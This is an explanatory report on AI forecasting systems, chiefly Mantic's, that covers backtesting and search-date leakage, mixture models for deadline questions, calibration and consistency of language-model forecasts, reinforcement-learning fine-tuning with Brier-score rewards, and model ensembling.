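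Mantic chose these cases to advertise its product. Its home page explains seven forecasts in detail, and Mantic beat the community on all of them. A Cup has dozens of questions, so even a system no better than the community overall could beat it on several.

One of the seven also shows the limits of good research. Meta had reported quarterly earnings of between $6.03 and $7.96 per share over the previous year, and Mantic and the community both centred their forecasts for the next quarter on $6.50 to $7.50. Mantic's system found that a new US tax law would raise Meta's tax rate, so it gave a very low result a higher probability than the community did. Meta reported $1.05. The system had identified the right cause but badly underestimated its effect.

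### Testing on past questions

To test whether a new search method improves forecasts, a builder can run the system on questions that have already resolved, letting it see only what was available when people were forecasting them. This is called backtesting, and it is much faster than trying the method on live questions and waiting months for the answers.

FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* explains that backtesting is harder with language models than with ordinary statistical models because a language model cannot forget what it learned in training. The test questions therefore have to resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff. FutureSearch's example is New York's mayoral election in November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cutoff was a few months earlier, so it could make a real forecast of whether Zohran Mamdani would win.

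Test questions soon become unsuitable for newer models, which may already know the outcomes. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* uses questions suited to models with knowledge cutoffs before October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose cutoff was in January 2026, showed signs of already knowing some of the outcomes, so the researchers could not test it on these questions.

The search tool is the other source of leaks. An agent researching Mamdani on today's internet would immediately learn who won. Many researchers have tried to prevent this by asking the search engine only for pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested this precaution in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026). They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions, set the date limit to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question through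 Google. They repeated the test with DuckDuckGo. A language model then graded each page on how much it revealed about the answer.

On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major later information, and 41% had a page that directly revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. Most individual pages were clean, with about a third containing anything from after the date limit, but an agent that reads many pages needs only one bad one. The researchers found four main ways for later information to get through:

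| Type of leak | Example |
|---|---|
| Somebody updates an old page | A missile database first published in 2017 listed North Korean launches up to 2023 |
| New links appear beside an old article | A 2016 article had a "related" snippet about a missile launch in December 2023 |
| The date on the page is wrong | A page supposedly last updated in 2020 said that Finland had joined NATO in 2023 |
| An expected event is missing | A timeline of US-Iran conflict up to 2025 did not mention a war, which answered a question about war by 2024 |

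El Lahib and colleagues then gave different sets of pages to gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and had it forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025:

| Pages given to the model | Average pages per question | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with strong hints or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |

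The leaked pages made a forecaster that was barely better than a coin toss look excellent. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average effect across ordinary questions would be smaller. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way both times.

The safest remedy is to save the evidence before anyone knows the outcome. While a question is still open, FutureSearch sends out agents and stores the 10,000 to 20,000 pages they find. Its forecasting agents later search this collection instead of the internet. The first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million pages, and the second has 1,500 questions and 15 million pages. A little information about the outcome may still leak. El Lahib and colleagues point out that FutureSearch ranked the stored pages with today's Google, whose ranking may favour pages that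 later proved important.

Mantic continuously copies data from its suppliers into its own databases. When an agent works on a past question, its tools return only items that were available by the question's date. Mantic also keeps Wikipedia's complete edit history, 1.32 terabytes of text. An agent can use it to search by meaning through Wikipedia as it stood on any past day, and to read many old pages at once. Wikipedia's public interface searches only the current version and returns old versions one page at a time.

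Mantic built these databases partly for speed. It trains its agent by running thousands of forecasts at once, and its suppliers limit how often it may request data. Mantic estimates that requesting all its data directly from them would have made the November training run take about nine years. The databases also let Mantic write new questions about past dates, which FutureSearch's method allows only if FutureSearch has already collected the right pages. The drawback is that the agent can read only the sources that Mantic chose to store.

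Governments revise economic statistics, so a database that keeps only the latest figures may contain the answer to a past question. For example, one question on Mantic's home page asked how the UK would revise its payroll figure for May 2025. A fair test of that question requires the figures as they stood before the revision. Mantic says its economic data meet this standard but does not explain how it handles revisions.

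A sudden drop in accuracy on new questions is a typical sign of leakage. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Sury describes a study of AI trading agents that appeared to earn very high returns on historical data, sometimes thousands of percent. On data from after the models' training cutoffs, the best agents lost at least half of their performance, and many had no measurable advantage left. A drop can also have other causes, such as harder questions or a change in the market, so the test should be investigated before leakage is blamed.

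Metaculus' *FutureEval* warned that outside claims of bots matching the best people all relied on backtests and had not held up in live contests. Live results since then, including the near-tie between bots and Pros that Wilson reported for summer 2026, have made that warning out of date. Leakage cannot explain Mantic's Cup result, because nobody knew the answers when it forecast. But leakage matters in Mantic's own experiments, where a leaky test could lead the company to choose a search method that is good at finding answers but no better at forecasting.

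### Search as an advantage

If one search service were much better than the others, a bot builder could gain an advantage just by buying it. Metaculus compared search setups in its Spring 2026 bot tournament with eleven bots that all used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, but searched in different ways, including one that did no research.

The bot with Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with an average of 3.47 points per question, just ahead of the one with AskNews at 3.23. Metaculus concluded that no provider was clearly better than another. AskNews did have a fairly clear lead over three other setups, two from the search company Exa and one from Google, but its lead over the bot with no research could have been due to chance.

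The test could easily have missed an important difference. The 95% confidence interval for Sonar Pro spanned 11 points, from −2.04 to 8.99, while only five points per question separated the first and tenth bots in the full tournament. DeepSeek-R1 was also old by then, and a stronger model might make better use of good evidence. The tournament's 90-minute limit also made it impossible to measure the value of following the news for weeks.

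How a bot searches seems to matter more than where it searches. Metaculus found that prize-winning bots averaged about 1.7 research sources, compared with 1.0 for the others. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a correlation of 0.42 between the number of search providers and total score in the Fall 2025 tournament, which means the number of providers accounts for about 18% of the variation in scores. Some of that probably reflects effort, because a builder who pays for a second provider is likely to work harder on everything else too.

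Letting agents search repeatedly also tends to work better than a single round of searching. In Fall 2025, a Metaculus bot that searched this way came 10th, while Metaculus's best standard bot came 14th. The evidence for splitting questions into parts, as Mantic reportedly does, is weaker. *What AI forecasting strategy works best* found a correlation of only 0.24 between researching subquestions and score in the Spring 2026 survey of bot builders. With 41 bots, that could be due to chance.

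Mantic's March experiment, which used the same model as the leakage study, gpt-oss-120b, suggests a larger benefit from research. The model earned a baseline score of 38.6 with Mantic's research and its forecasting tools before any extra training, and never reached that score without them, even after training. Mantic removed the research and the tools together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It was also a backtest on questions from 2025, and any leak in the research would have exaggerated the benefit.

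In the leakage study, by contrast, more than 70 clean pages per question barely helped the model. El Lahib and colleagues used different questions from Mantic's, and they gave the model pages from a single round of searching, whereas Mantic gave it a summary written after its agents had followed up on what they found. If Mantic has an advantage in research, it therefore probably comes from choosing and condensing the evidence. Competitors can buy the same news, and Mantic's archive of old Wikipedia pages adds little on a live question, because everyone can read the current page.

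### What agents miss

An agent misses some evidence because it cannot open the page. De Neufville names JavaScript as a particular obstacle. Many websites use this programming language to load their content after the page opens, so a simple program finds an empty frame where a person sees a table of figures. This can hurt a forecast badly when that page will settle the question. The builder of GreeneiBot2, which won the Spring 2026 bot tournament, got around the problem by having the bot take screenshots of such pages and pass them to a model that reads images.

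Old articles can mislead an agent even when it can open and read them. In June 2025, a search about Revolut could have turned up reports from the previous summer that it had up to 12 months to finish, although its finance chief had since hinted at a later date. Checking the date on the page helps, but some dates are wrong. The bot cassi filters its search results for recency as well as relevance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

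Models also make facts up. *Better AI Fact Finding Through Model Choice*, by a bot builder, describes this as the main weakness of AI forecasters and says their reasoning is generally fine. An invented fact is especially dangerous in a two-phase system because the prediction model can't check the summary against the original source.

De Neufville also finds that agents sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make. Splitting a question among several agents could make this worse. On BRICS, for instance, one agent might read about the new "partner country" status and another about countries hoping to join. Neither would see that the new status made full membership less urgent. The prediction model would have to make that connection, and it could do so only if the summary included both facts.

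## Turning evidence into a probability

Mantic's prediction model turns the research summary into a probability. In the design that Mantic published in March 2026, for questions about whether an event will happen before a certain date, the model describes a few ways the event could come about and gives each a weight and a spread of possible dates. The probability is then calculated from those weights and dates instead of being named directly by the model.

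### Scenarios and dates

This combination is a mixture model. With K scenarios, the probability that the event happens within t days is

P(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + w_K F_K(t)

Each w is the probability that a scenario is the right one, so the weights add up to 1. Each F(t) is the chance that the event happens within t days if that scenario is right. According to the March post at Thinking Machines Lab, the language model chooses the number of scenarios, their weights and the parameters of each curve. Mantic does not say which kinds of curve the model can choose from. The simplest is the exponential, which assumes the same risk every day:

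F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m)

where m is the average wait in days.

In an invented example, a question asks whether two governments will sign a trade deal within 90 days. The model assigns a 70% probability to slow talks, with an average wait of 1,000 days, and 30% to a push for a quick deal, with an average wait of 60 days.

| Scenario | Weight | Chance within 90 days | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|
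| Slow talks | 70% | 1 − e^(−90/1000) = 8.6% | 6.0% |
| Quick deal | 30% | 1 − e^(−90/60) = 77.7% | 23.3% |
| Combined forecast | 100% | | 29.3% |

Now suppose 60 days pass without a deal or any other news. Less time is left, which lowers the forecast to 14% if the weights stay the same. But the weights should change too, because a quick deal would probably have happened by now. The chance of 60 days without a deal is 94% under slow talks and only 37% under a quick deal. Multiplying the weights by these chances gives 0.659 and 0.110. Dividing 0.110 by the sum of the two gives the quick deal a new weight of 14%, which lowers the forecast to 8%.

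| Days left | Weight on a quick deal | Forecast | Forecast if the weight stayed at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| 60 | 21% | 18% | 23% |
| 30 | 14% | 8% | 14% |

A system that makes a fresh forecast each day has to account for this on its own. If the language model is given much the same summary on day 60 and outputs 30% again, its forecast will be too high.

The forecast in this example is also most sensitive to errors in the weights. Raising the quick deal's average wait from 60 days to 90 lowers the original forecast only to 25%, while raising its weight from 30% to 50% instead lifts the forecast to 43%. The formula cannot supply the weights, so the forecast still depends on the model's judgment.

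A mixture can also approximate Mantic's forecast on a question from its home page, although Mantic does not say whether its 2025 system used one. After Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025, forecasters had to predict whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would appear in public before 14 July. Mantic's system found that he normally appeared two to four times a month. At three times a month, the chance of at least one appearance in 28 days is about 94%. The system lowered this because he might be injured or in hiding, and its forecasts that June had a median of 70%. A mixture gives about the same number with two-thirds weight on normal behaviour and one-third on a scenario, such as hiding, where the chance of an appearance is 20%. The Metaculus community forecast was 20–30% from 20 June, as if nearly all the weight were on hiding. Khamenei attended a religious event in Tehran on 5 July.

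### Asking for a number directly

The usual alternative is to have the model reason about the evidence and then state a percentage. This suits events that can happen only on a fixed date, such as an invitation at a summit, because a constant daily risk does not apply to them. It also avoids the need for an average wait when there is no real basis for estimating one.

The main risk is that the probability a model states is only loosely connected to its reasoning. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found that models often fall back on cautious or generic values. They also calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, but this was not clearly better or worse than using the stated probability. They tested small models of up to 8 billion parameters, so today's leading models may do better.

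A model that answers each question separately can also give inconsistent answers, such as a higher chance that a candidate wins by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. A mixture prevents the equivalent mistake with deadlines, because the probability on a single curve never falls as the deadline gets later. Forecasts from separate runs, or for different events, can still be inconsistent with each other.

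*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured such contradictions by calculating how much a gambler could win from them for certain. In one case, a model gave a 40.0% chance that a stock would fall the next day by less than its typical daily move, and a 38.3% chance that it would rise by less than that. These add up to 78.3%, but the model gave an 81.7% chance that the stock would do one or the other. At those prices, a gambler who bought bets on both parts and sold a bet on the whole would gain about 3 cents per dollar of payout whatever the stock did.

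Of the 15 models tested, gpt-oss-120b, which Mantic fine-tuned in its March experiment, was the most consistent. Its guaranteed loss averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked, against 20 cents for the worst model. Naming the company or adding a news headline to the prompt made gpt-oss-120b's answers less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase the contradictions tenfold. This is a concern for any bot that gives its model many paragraphs of news.

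By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reported that most models already handled nested and mutually exclusive events reliably, and de Neufville wrote in August 2026 that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%. But a model that understands this rule can still break it when it answers related questions in separate sessions, as Andrews and Sarkar's models did. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests consistency both across separate sessions and within a single chat, and treats the second as the weaker requirement.

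A bot loses points when its forecasts contradict each other. Suppose it gives an event 70% and the event's opposite 60%. Changing these to 55% and 45% would gain about 8 points across the two questions if the event happens and 12 if it does not. The Cup seldom includes questions on both an event and its opposite, so the direct loss is small. The contradiction matters more as a sign that at least one of the probabilities is wrong.

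Making related forecasts consistent does not show which one is wrong. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used the forecaster's written reasoning to decide. For each question, they generated related ones, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 research and forecast them all separately, and trained a small second model to read the whole set and revise it. The average Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the contradictions shrank by more than 80%. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set improved the score by only 2.8%, and the second model's gain was about as small without the written reasoning. Much of the benefit may come from having more forecasts to work with, since averaging ten runs on the original question improved the score by 6.6%.

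### Numerical questions

On numerical questions, Mantic's November 2026 agent can run code and submits a full probability distribution. Mantic has published medians and ranges from its 2025 tournament system, but not the method that produced them.

The question about Meta's earnings shows why the unlikely values matter. An ordinary increase in Meta's tax rate, which had been 11% the quarter before, would have made little difference. If Meta was on course to earn $7 a share at 11%, a rate of 20% would have left about $6.30. Reducing earnings to the actual $1.05 through tax alone would have required a rate of about 87%. The result came from a large one-off charge, so a good forecast needed a separate scenario for such a charge, with earnings well below the usual $6 to $8.

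Mantic does not say how much more probability it gave a very low result than the community did. As a hypothetical example, suppose one forecaster gives a one-off charge a 3% chance, another gives it 0.3%, and they otherwise agree. The first forecaster's log score is 2.3 higher if the charge occurs and less than 0.03 lower if it does not, so the first forecaster scores better on average if the true chance is above 1.2%.

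The recall votes in Taiwan were hard to forecast because they were not independent. Mantic's system forecast that four of 24 legislators would lose their seats, with a 50% chance that the number would be between two and seven. The community's range was four to ten. The system cited the requirement that yes votes exceed a quarter of a district's registered voters, and the fact that only one sitting national legislator had ever been recalled. If each of the 24 had independently faced a one-in-six chance of recall, the expected number would also have been four, but the chance of no recalls would have been only 1.3%. Mantic gave that outcome a 10% chance, and no legislators were recalled. The higher figure makes sense when a single national campaign drives every vote, because a weak campaign is likely to fail everywhere.

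Mantic's system gave a 15% chance that the revision to Britain's payroll figures would be an increase of more than 20,000 jobs, while the community gave 3%. The actual increase was 132,000. The middle half of Mantic's distribution ran from −6,700 to +14,400, so both forecasts were much too narrow, though Mantic's was less so.

In all three cases, the outcome fell outside the central part of Mantic's distribution. Mantic selected these cases as successes, so they cannot show whether its ranges are generally too narrow. Its backtest on company revenues is a better test. The system forecast quarterly results for 46 companies two days before their earnings calls, covering late 2024 to mid-2025. Of the first 20 forecasts listed, 17 include a 50% range, and the actual revenue fell inside it eight times. Ranges of the right width would contain the actual revenue eight or nine times on average, so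 these show no sign of being too narrow.

In seven of the nine misses, however, the company earned more than the top of the range. Mantic's estimates mostly stayed close to analysts' forecasts and the companies' own guidance, which were also too low in those seven cases. The system's reasoning included Visa's tendency to beat expectations modestly, but its range stopped at $10.0 billion, and Visa reported $10.2 billion.

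### Overconfidence

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time and 90% ranges contain the answer about 90% of the time. General-purpose models' 90% ranges contain the answer less often than that. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions, letting them search a collection of news articles before giving 90% ranges. The ranges from the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and those from the worst, DeepSeek v3.2, 61.5%.

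The models did worst on large numbers. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. All of the models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so the ranges partly reflected how hard each question was. The models date from before the Summer 2026 Cup, and newer versions within a family generally did better than older ones. Mantic's system may also correct for the problem in ways the company has not published.

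Overconfidence is hard to detect in a handful of results because it often improves the score. In the November post at Thinking Machines Lab, Mantic compared a well-calibrated forecast with an overconfident one in 250 simulated outcomes. The overconfident forecast scored higher 60% of the time, but its occasional losses were so large that the well-calibrated forecast's average log score was better by 1.16.

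Bots also become overconfident by misreading the question. Some builders reported that their bots mistook open questions for resolved ones and submitted near-certain forecasts. Capping forecasts at, say, 3% and 97% limits the damage from such errors. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38% of the prize-winning bots in Metaculus's Fall 2025 bot tournament capped their forecasts, and that these bots tended to finish higher than the other winners. However, capping slightly lowers a bot's score on questions where near-certainty is justified.

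Platt scaling corrects every forecast with the same formula. The bot's builder converts each probability p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies by one constant and adds another. A multiplier of 0.8 alone turns 90% into 85%. The builder chooses the constants that would have worked best on past questions, so the correction helps only if the bot keeps making the same kind of mistake. Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in two earlier tournaments. In tests by Yuan, Alur and colleagues, it made forecasts slightly worse.

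### Updating

Mantic's system put the probability that the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026 at around 30% from mid-September 2025, then raised it steadily to 54% by mid-October, as American strikes on boats continued. The community forecast rose from about 20% to 40% over the same period and reached 50% in late October, after commenters pointed to the military buildup. The attack came before the deadline. While the forecasts were at 54% and 40%, Mantic's earned about 30 points a day more than a forecast matching the community's would have.

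The news raised the forecast by more than the difference between 30% and 54%, because the forecast would otherwise have fallen as the time left shrank. Under a constant daily risk, a 30% forecast in mid-September would have dropped to about 23% by mid-October without any news. In odds, 23% is about 0.3 to 1 and 54% is about 1.2 to 1. The system was therefore treating the month's events as about four times as likely if an attack was coming as if it was not.

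Mantic's system made daily forecasts on a different kind of question, China's solar installations in July 2025. This question was about an amount, not whether something would happen in time, so a day without news was no reason to lower the estimate. The forecast should move when relevant news arrives, and its range should usually narrow as more becomes known about July.

Starting afresh each day can lower a bot's score, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the right forecast is 50% and a bot alternates between 40% and 60%. It loses about 2 points however the question resolves, or about 100 points over fifty such questions. Averaging several runs reduces the loss.

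A good forecaster's existing evidence should not imply that its forecast will rise or fall on average. If a bot's forecast is 30% but its evidence implies an average forecast of 40% next week, the forecast should already be higher. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The trade-deal example has the property even though its forecast falls on every quiet day. Over the first 60 days, there is a 23% chance of a deal, which takes the forecast to 100%, and a 77% chance of no deal, which takes it to 8%. The average is 29%, the same as the starting forecast.

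*Martingale Score* (2025) turns this into a test of whether a forecast's current value predicts its next change, and applies it to language models on questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. If high forecasts tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, the model is becoming entrenched in its view, as *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) explains. The opposite pattern suggests over-reaction, but random variation between runs can also produce it, because a forecast that is too high by chance today will probably be lower tomorrow.

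Yuan, Ding and Vlachos tested models for slow updating by giving them 1,613 pairs of a Metaculus question and a relevant news item. The models' forecasts often moved in the same direction as the Metaculus community's, but much too little. But the community is an imperfect standard. It was slower than Mantic on Venezuela, so a bot that copied its movements would have lost points.

When forecasters update too much, it is often because they have counted the same news twice. If a forecaster puts the chance of an attack at 30% and reads a report that is twice as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it isn't, the forecast should rise to 46%. If a second article repeats the report and the forecaster doubles the odds again, the forecast reaches 63% without any new evidence. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) runs into this problem when it updates by explicit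 calculation. A language model rates how typical each new finding would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and the program adjusts the log-odds to match. Adding up these adjustments counts related findings too many times, so the method has to take earlier evidence into account.

Telling a model to reason this way does not replace the calculation. In two rounds of Metaculus experiments, prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did significantly worse than other prompts, though the samples were small.

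## Choosing, training and combining the language models

Mantic has not said which language models it used in the Summer 2026 Cup. It has said more about earlier seasons, and in March and November 2026 it published experiments in training models specifically to forecast.

### Models by season

| Period | Models | Trained for forecasting? |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 Cup | Models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek | No |
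| Fall 2025 Cup | Off-the-shelf models, not named | No |
| Spring 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Summer 2026 Cup | Not disclosed, possibly GPT-6 and Kimi K3 | Possibly some |
| November 2026, after the Cup | Inkling 2 Small | Yes |

In the March post at Thinking Machines Lab, Mantic says it achieved its Cup results through Fall 2025 without fine-tuning. It therefore finished eighth and then fourth with general-purpose models that its rivals could also use.

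Metaculus's bot with Gemini 2.5 Pro also used an untuned model, and it came 23rd in Fall 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Mantic's lead over that bot must have come from better research, newer models, or better ways of prompting and combining them. The same review estimates that good scaffolding improves a bot's forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

The only clue to the models Mantic used in the Summer 2026 Cup is Eclibra's October article. It reports that Mantic's blog mentions GPT-6, from OpenAI, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. It also reports that Mantic has trained some of its models on forecasting tasks. The article describes Mantic's general method and doesn't connect either model to the Cup.

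Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*), about seven weeks before the Cup resolved. Any forecasts Mantic made before then count towards the final scores but must have been made without it. Moonshot said K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model, so Mantic had a good reason to try it partway through the season.

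Mantic may also have used a Kimi model it had trained itself. In March, it named Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the series, as a larger model it could train next. Mantic hasn't confirmed using such a model in the Cup, or said whether it changed models during the season, how many runs it combined, or how much weight it gave each model.

A confirmed list of models would not be enough to judge how well the system forecasts, because the same model can forecast much better when it reasons for longer. In its Spring 2026 bot tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, with the same prompt, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. If the setting made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256, but they are not fully independent because the bots all answered the same questions. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3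 points per question at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one, a wider gap than the one between the first and twelfth of Metaculus's 65 bots.

### How Mantic trained a forecaster

For its March experiment, Mantic started with gpt-oss-120b. Among the models available on Tinker, only Kimi K2.5 made better forecasts before training, but gpt-oss-120b was cheaper and faster. Mantic trained only the prediction model, so each question came with a fixed summary of research that other agents had done.

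The training required questions whose answers Mantic knew and the model didn't. Mantic used language models to generate about 10,000 of them, all asking whether an event would happen before a certain date. They covered August 2024 to December 2025, a period after the model's knowledge cutoff. The training then repeated four steps:

1. The model forecasts the same question eight times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the eight lines of reasoning differ and lead to different probabilities.
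2. A program scores each forecast against the known outcome. Mantic used the Brier score for this, so a forecast closer to the outcome earns a higher reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward. The difference is called the advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Text that led to an above-average forecast becomes more likely, and text that led to a below-average one becomes less likely.

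This is a policy-gradient method. The "policy" is the model's tendency to write one thing and not another, and the "gradient" is the direction in which to adjust the parameters. For each question, the adjustment is proportional to

A₁ ∇ln π(y₁) + A₂ ∇ln π(y₂) + … + A₈ ∇ln π(y₈)

where A is a forecast's advantage, π(y) is the probability that the model would write the text y, and ∇ gives the change in parameters that raises ln π(y) fastest. A positive advantage moves the model towards writing that text again, and a negative one moves it away.

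Here is an invented example with four forecasts instead of eight. The reward is 1 minus the Brier score. If the event happens, the four rewards are 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, with an average of 0.70.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average if the true chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.10 |
| 40% | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| 60% | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
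| 80% | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.02 |

On any single question, the training encourages one of the extreme forecasts most. It encourages the 60% forecast most only over many similar questions, which is one reason Mantic needed thousands of questions.

Using the Brier score also helped keep the groups small. Two forecasts of the same event almost never have exactly the same probability, so there is nearly always a difference for the model to learn from. When a model trains on a mathematics problem, all eight answers may be right, in which case every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

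The method resembles GRPO, a common way of training models to reason, but Mantic left out the usual step of dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That step would give a group of forecasts between 48% and 52% about as much influence as a group between 20% and 80%, even though the differences in the first group hardly matter.

Mantic used a batch size of 64 and found that larger batches tended to make training unstable. If the 64 refers to questions, each adjustment used 512 forecasts, and one pass through the 10,000 questions took about 156 adjustments.

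Training can also become unstable because the program that generates the forecasts and the one that calculates the adjustments are usually separate, and they can compute slightly different probabilities of the model writing a given text. Mantic corrected for this by reweighting each text's advantage. If the second program's probability is 1.2 times the first's, the advantage counts 1.2 times as much. Mantic found the mismatch smaller on Tinker than with common open-source tools, though it reported this on the website of the company that sells Tinker.

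### Why a bounded reward trains more steadily

The Cup uses the log score, but Mantic found that training on the Brier score was more stable. It suggested that this was because the Brier score always lies between 0 and 1, while the log score can fall very far. The table shows the effect of lowering the lowest of the four forecasts from 20% to 1% when the event happens.

| Forecast | Advantage with a Brier reward | Advantage with a log reward |
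|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.60 | −3.04 |
| 40% | +0.03 | +0.65 |
| 60% | +0.23 | +1.05 |
| 80% | +0.35 | +1.34 |

Changing the lowest forecast from 20% to 1% nearly quadruples the size of its advantage under the log score, but less than doubles it under the Brier score. A single bad forecast can therefore cause a much larger adjustment than usual under the log score. It also distorts the rewards for the other forecasts by lowering the average score. The 40% forecast was on the wrong side of 50%, but under the log score it is reinforced about half as strongly as the 80% forecast, compared with about a fourteenth as strongly under the Brier score.

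The drawback is that a Brier reward barely trains a model to distinguish unlikely events from very unlikely ones. If an event has a 0.1% chance, forecasting 1% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.00008. Forecasting 50% for an event with a 60% chance worsens it by 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. Under the log score, the expected penalty for the first error is a third of the penalty for the second. A model trained with a Brier reward could therefore lose points in the Cup on the many questions about events that probably won't happen.

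### Results on questions from 2025

Mantic tested the model on questions from Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025, using only those about whether an event would happen by a deadline. It scored the model's forecasts with the baseline score.

| Forecaster | Average baseline score |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 0 |
| 18.8% on every question | 22.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 38.6 |
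| gpt-oss-120b after training | 45.8 |

The 18.8% is the share of similar questions that resolved as yes in the previous quarter's tournament. Before training, gpt-oss-120b scored below all the leading general-purpose models in the comparison. After training, it scored slightly higher than the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro. More training brought no improvement.

A baseline score of 38.6 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 65% on what actually happened, and 45.8 corresponds to about 69%. The gain is about 5 peer-score points per question, or 275 over a Cup of 55 questions, which is more than twice the gap between laertes and Mantic on 20 August. But Mantic would have gained that much only if it had been using untrained gpt-oss-120b. It could already use Gemini 3 Pro, and replacing that with the trained model would have gained it very little.

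Training improved the model's score by 7 points when it had Mantic's research and tools for building mixture models, but by only 3 without them. Mantic concludes that the research and tools make training more effective, as well as improving the model's forecasts before training. A simple explanation is that research lets the model learn which evidence to trust, while a model without it can learn little beyond how often events of a given kind happen.

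For these results, Mantic compared only models from 2025 whose knowledge cutoffs came before the test tournament began. Gemini 3 Pro was the best model in that test, but the results don't show how the trained model would compare with those available by the summer of 2026. Mantic did not use the more recent Fall 2025 tournament because it considered the questions worse, noting that they separated strong forecasters from weak ones less clearly.

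Another concern is that the training questions ran until December 2025, months after the test period. The research supplied with a question from November 2025, for example, might mention events from the spring. The trained model could have learned about the test period this way, while Gemini 3 Pro could not. The effect is probably small, because training rewarded the model only for its forecasts, not for remembering the news in the research.

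A strict split by date would remove the concern. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public recipe for training a forecaster on Tinker, splits its events at 20 October 2025. It trains on 613 events that had closed by then, tests on 207 that began later, and drops another 49 that were still open on that date.

### Other attempts at training

Mantic's experiment built on Turtel and colleagues' *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also used the Brier score as a reward and trained on more than 100,000 events in sequence. On 1,265 questions from Polymarket, the paper's ensemble of seven runs had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. The ensemble's probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about six percentage points on average.

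Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Chinese model Qwen3 on questions they had generated automatically from daily news. The questions were open-ended, so the model had to name an answer and give its confidence in it. With a Brier reward alone, a model could get a perfect score by naming a wrong answer and giving it a 0% chance, so the researchers also rewarded correct answers. Like Mantic, they found that giving the model relevant articles improved its forecasts.

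Training can also give disappointing results. *Scaffolding vs Reinforcement Finetuning for AI Forecasting* describes a bot that used a trained version of OpenAI's o4-mini and had mixed results against simpler bots in a Metaculus tournament. The test had only 35 questions, and the trained bot also had a more complex scaffold, so its builder couldn't tell whether the training or the scaffold had held it back. One diagnosis was that the model had learned to reason about research but not to find good research.

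Mantic's March model had the same limitation because it worked only from stored summaries. Mantic listed search during training as one of its next steps.

### Why different models help each other

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the prize-winning bots in Metaculus's Fall 2025 tournament combined several forecasts. Under log scoring, the average of several forecasts always scores at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average. For example, if one model says 80% and another says 40%, their average is 60%. If the event happens, the 60% forecast scores −0.51, while the two models' scores average −0.57. If it doesn't, the figures are −0.92 and −1.06.

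That guarantee says nothing about beating the best member. To do that, an ensemble needs models that are accurate and also make different mistakes. In a simple case, N models have errors of the same typical size, and r is the correlation between any two models' errors. Averaging them leaves this share of a single model's average squared error:

(1 + (N − 1) × r) / N

| Correlation between errors | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models | 30 models |
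|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 55% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, combining thirty models is hardly better than combining two. Language models' errors are likely to be correlated because the models are trained on much of the same text, and within one bot they are usually given the same research. If that research leaves out an important fact, every model in the ensemble will miss it.

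A slightly worse model can still be worth giving a large weight if its errors aren't too closely correlated with the other model's. Suppose a second model's typical error is 10% larger than the first's. The best mix gives the second model 4% of the weight if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and 41% if the correlation is 0.5.

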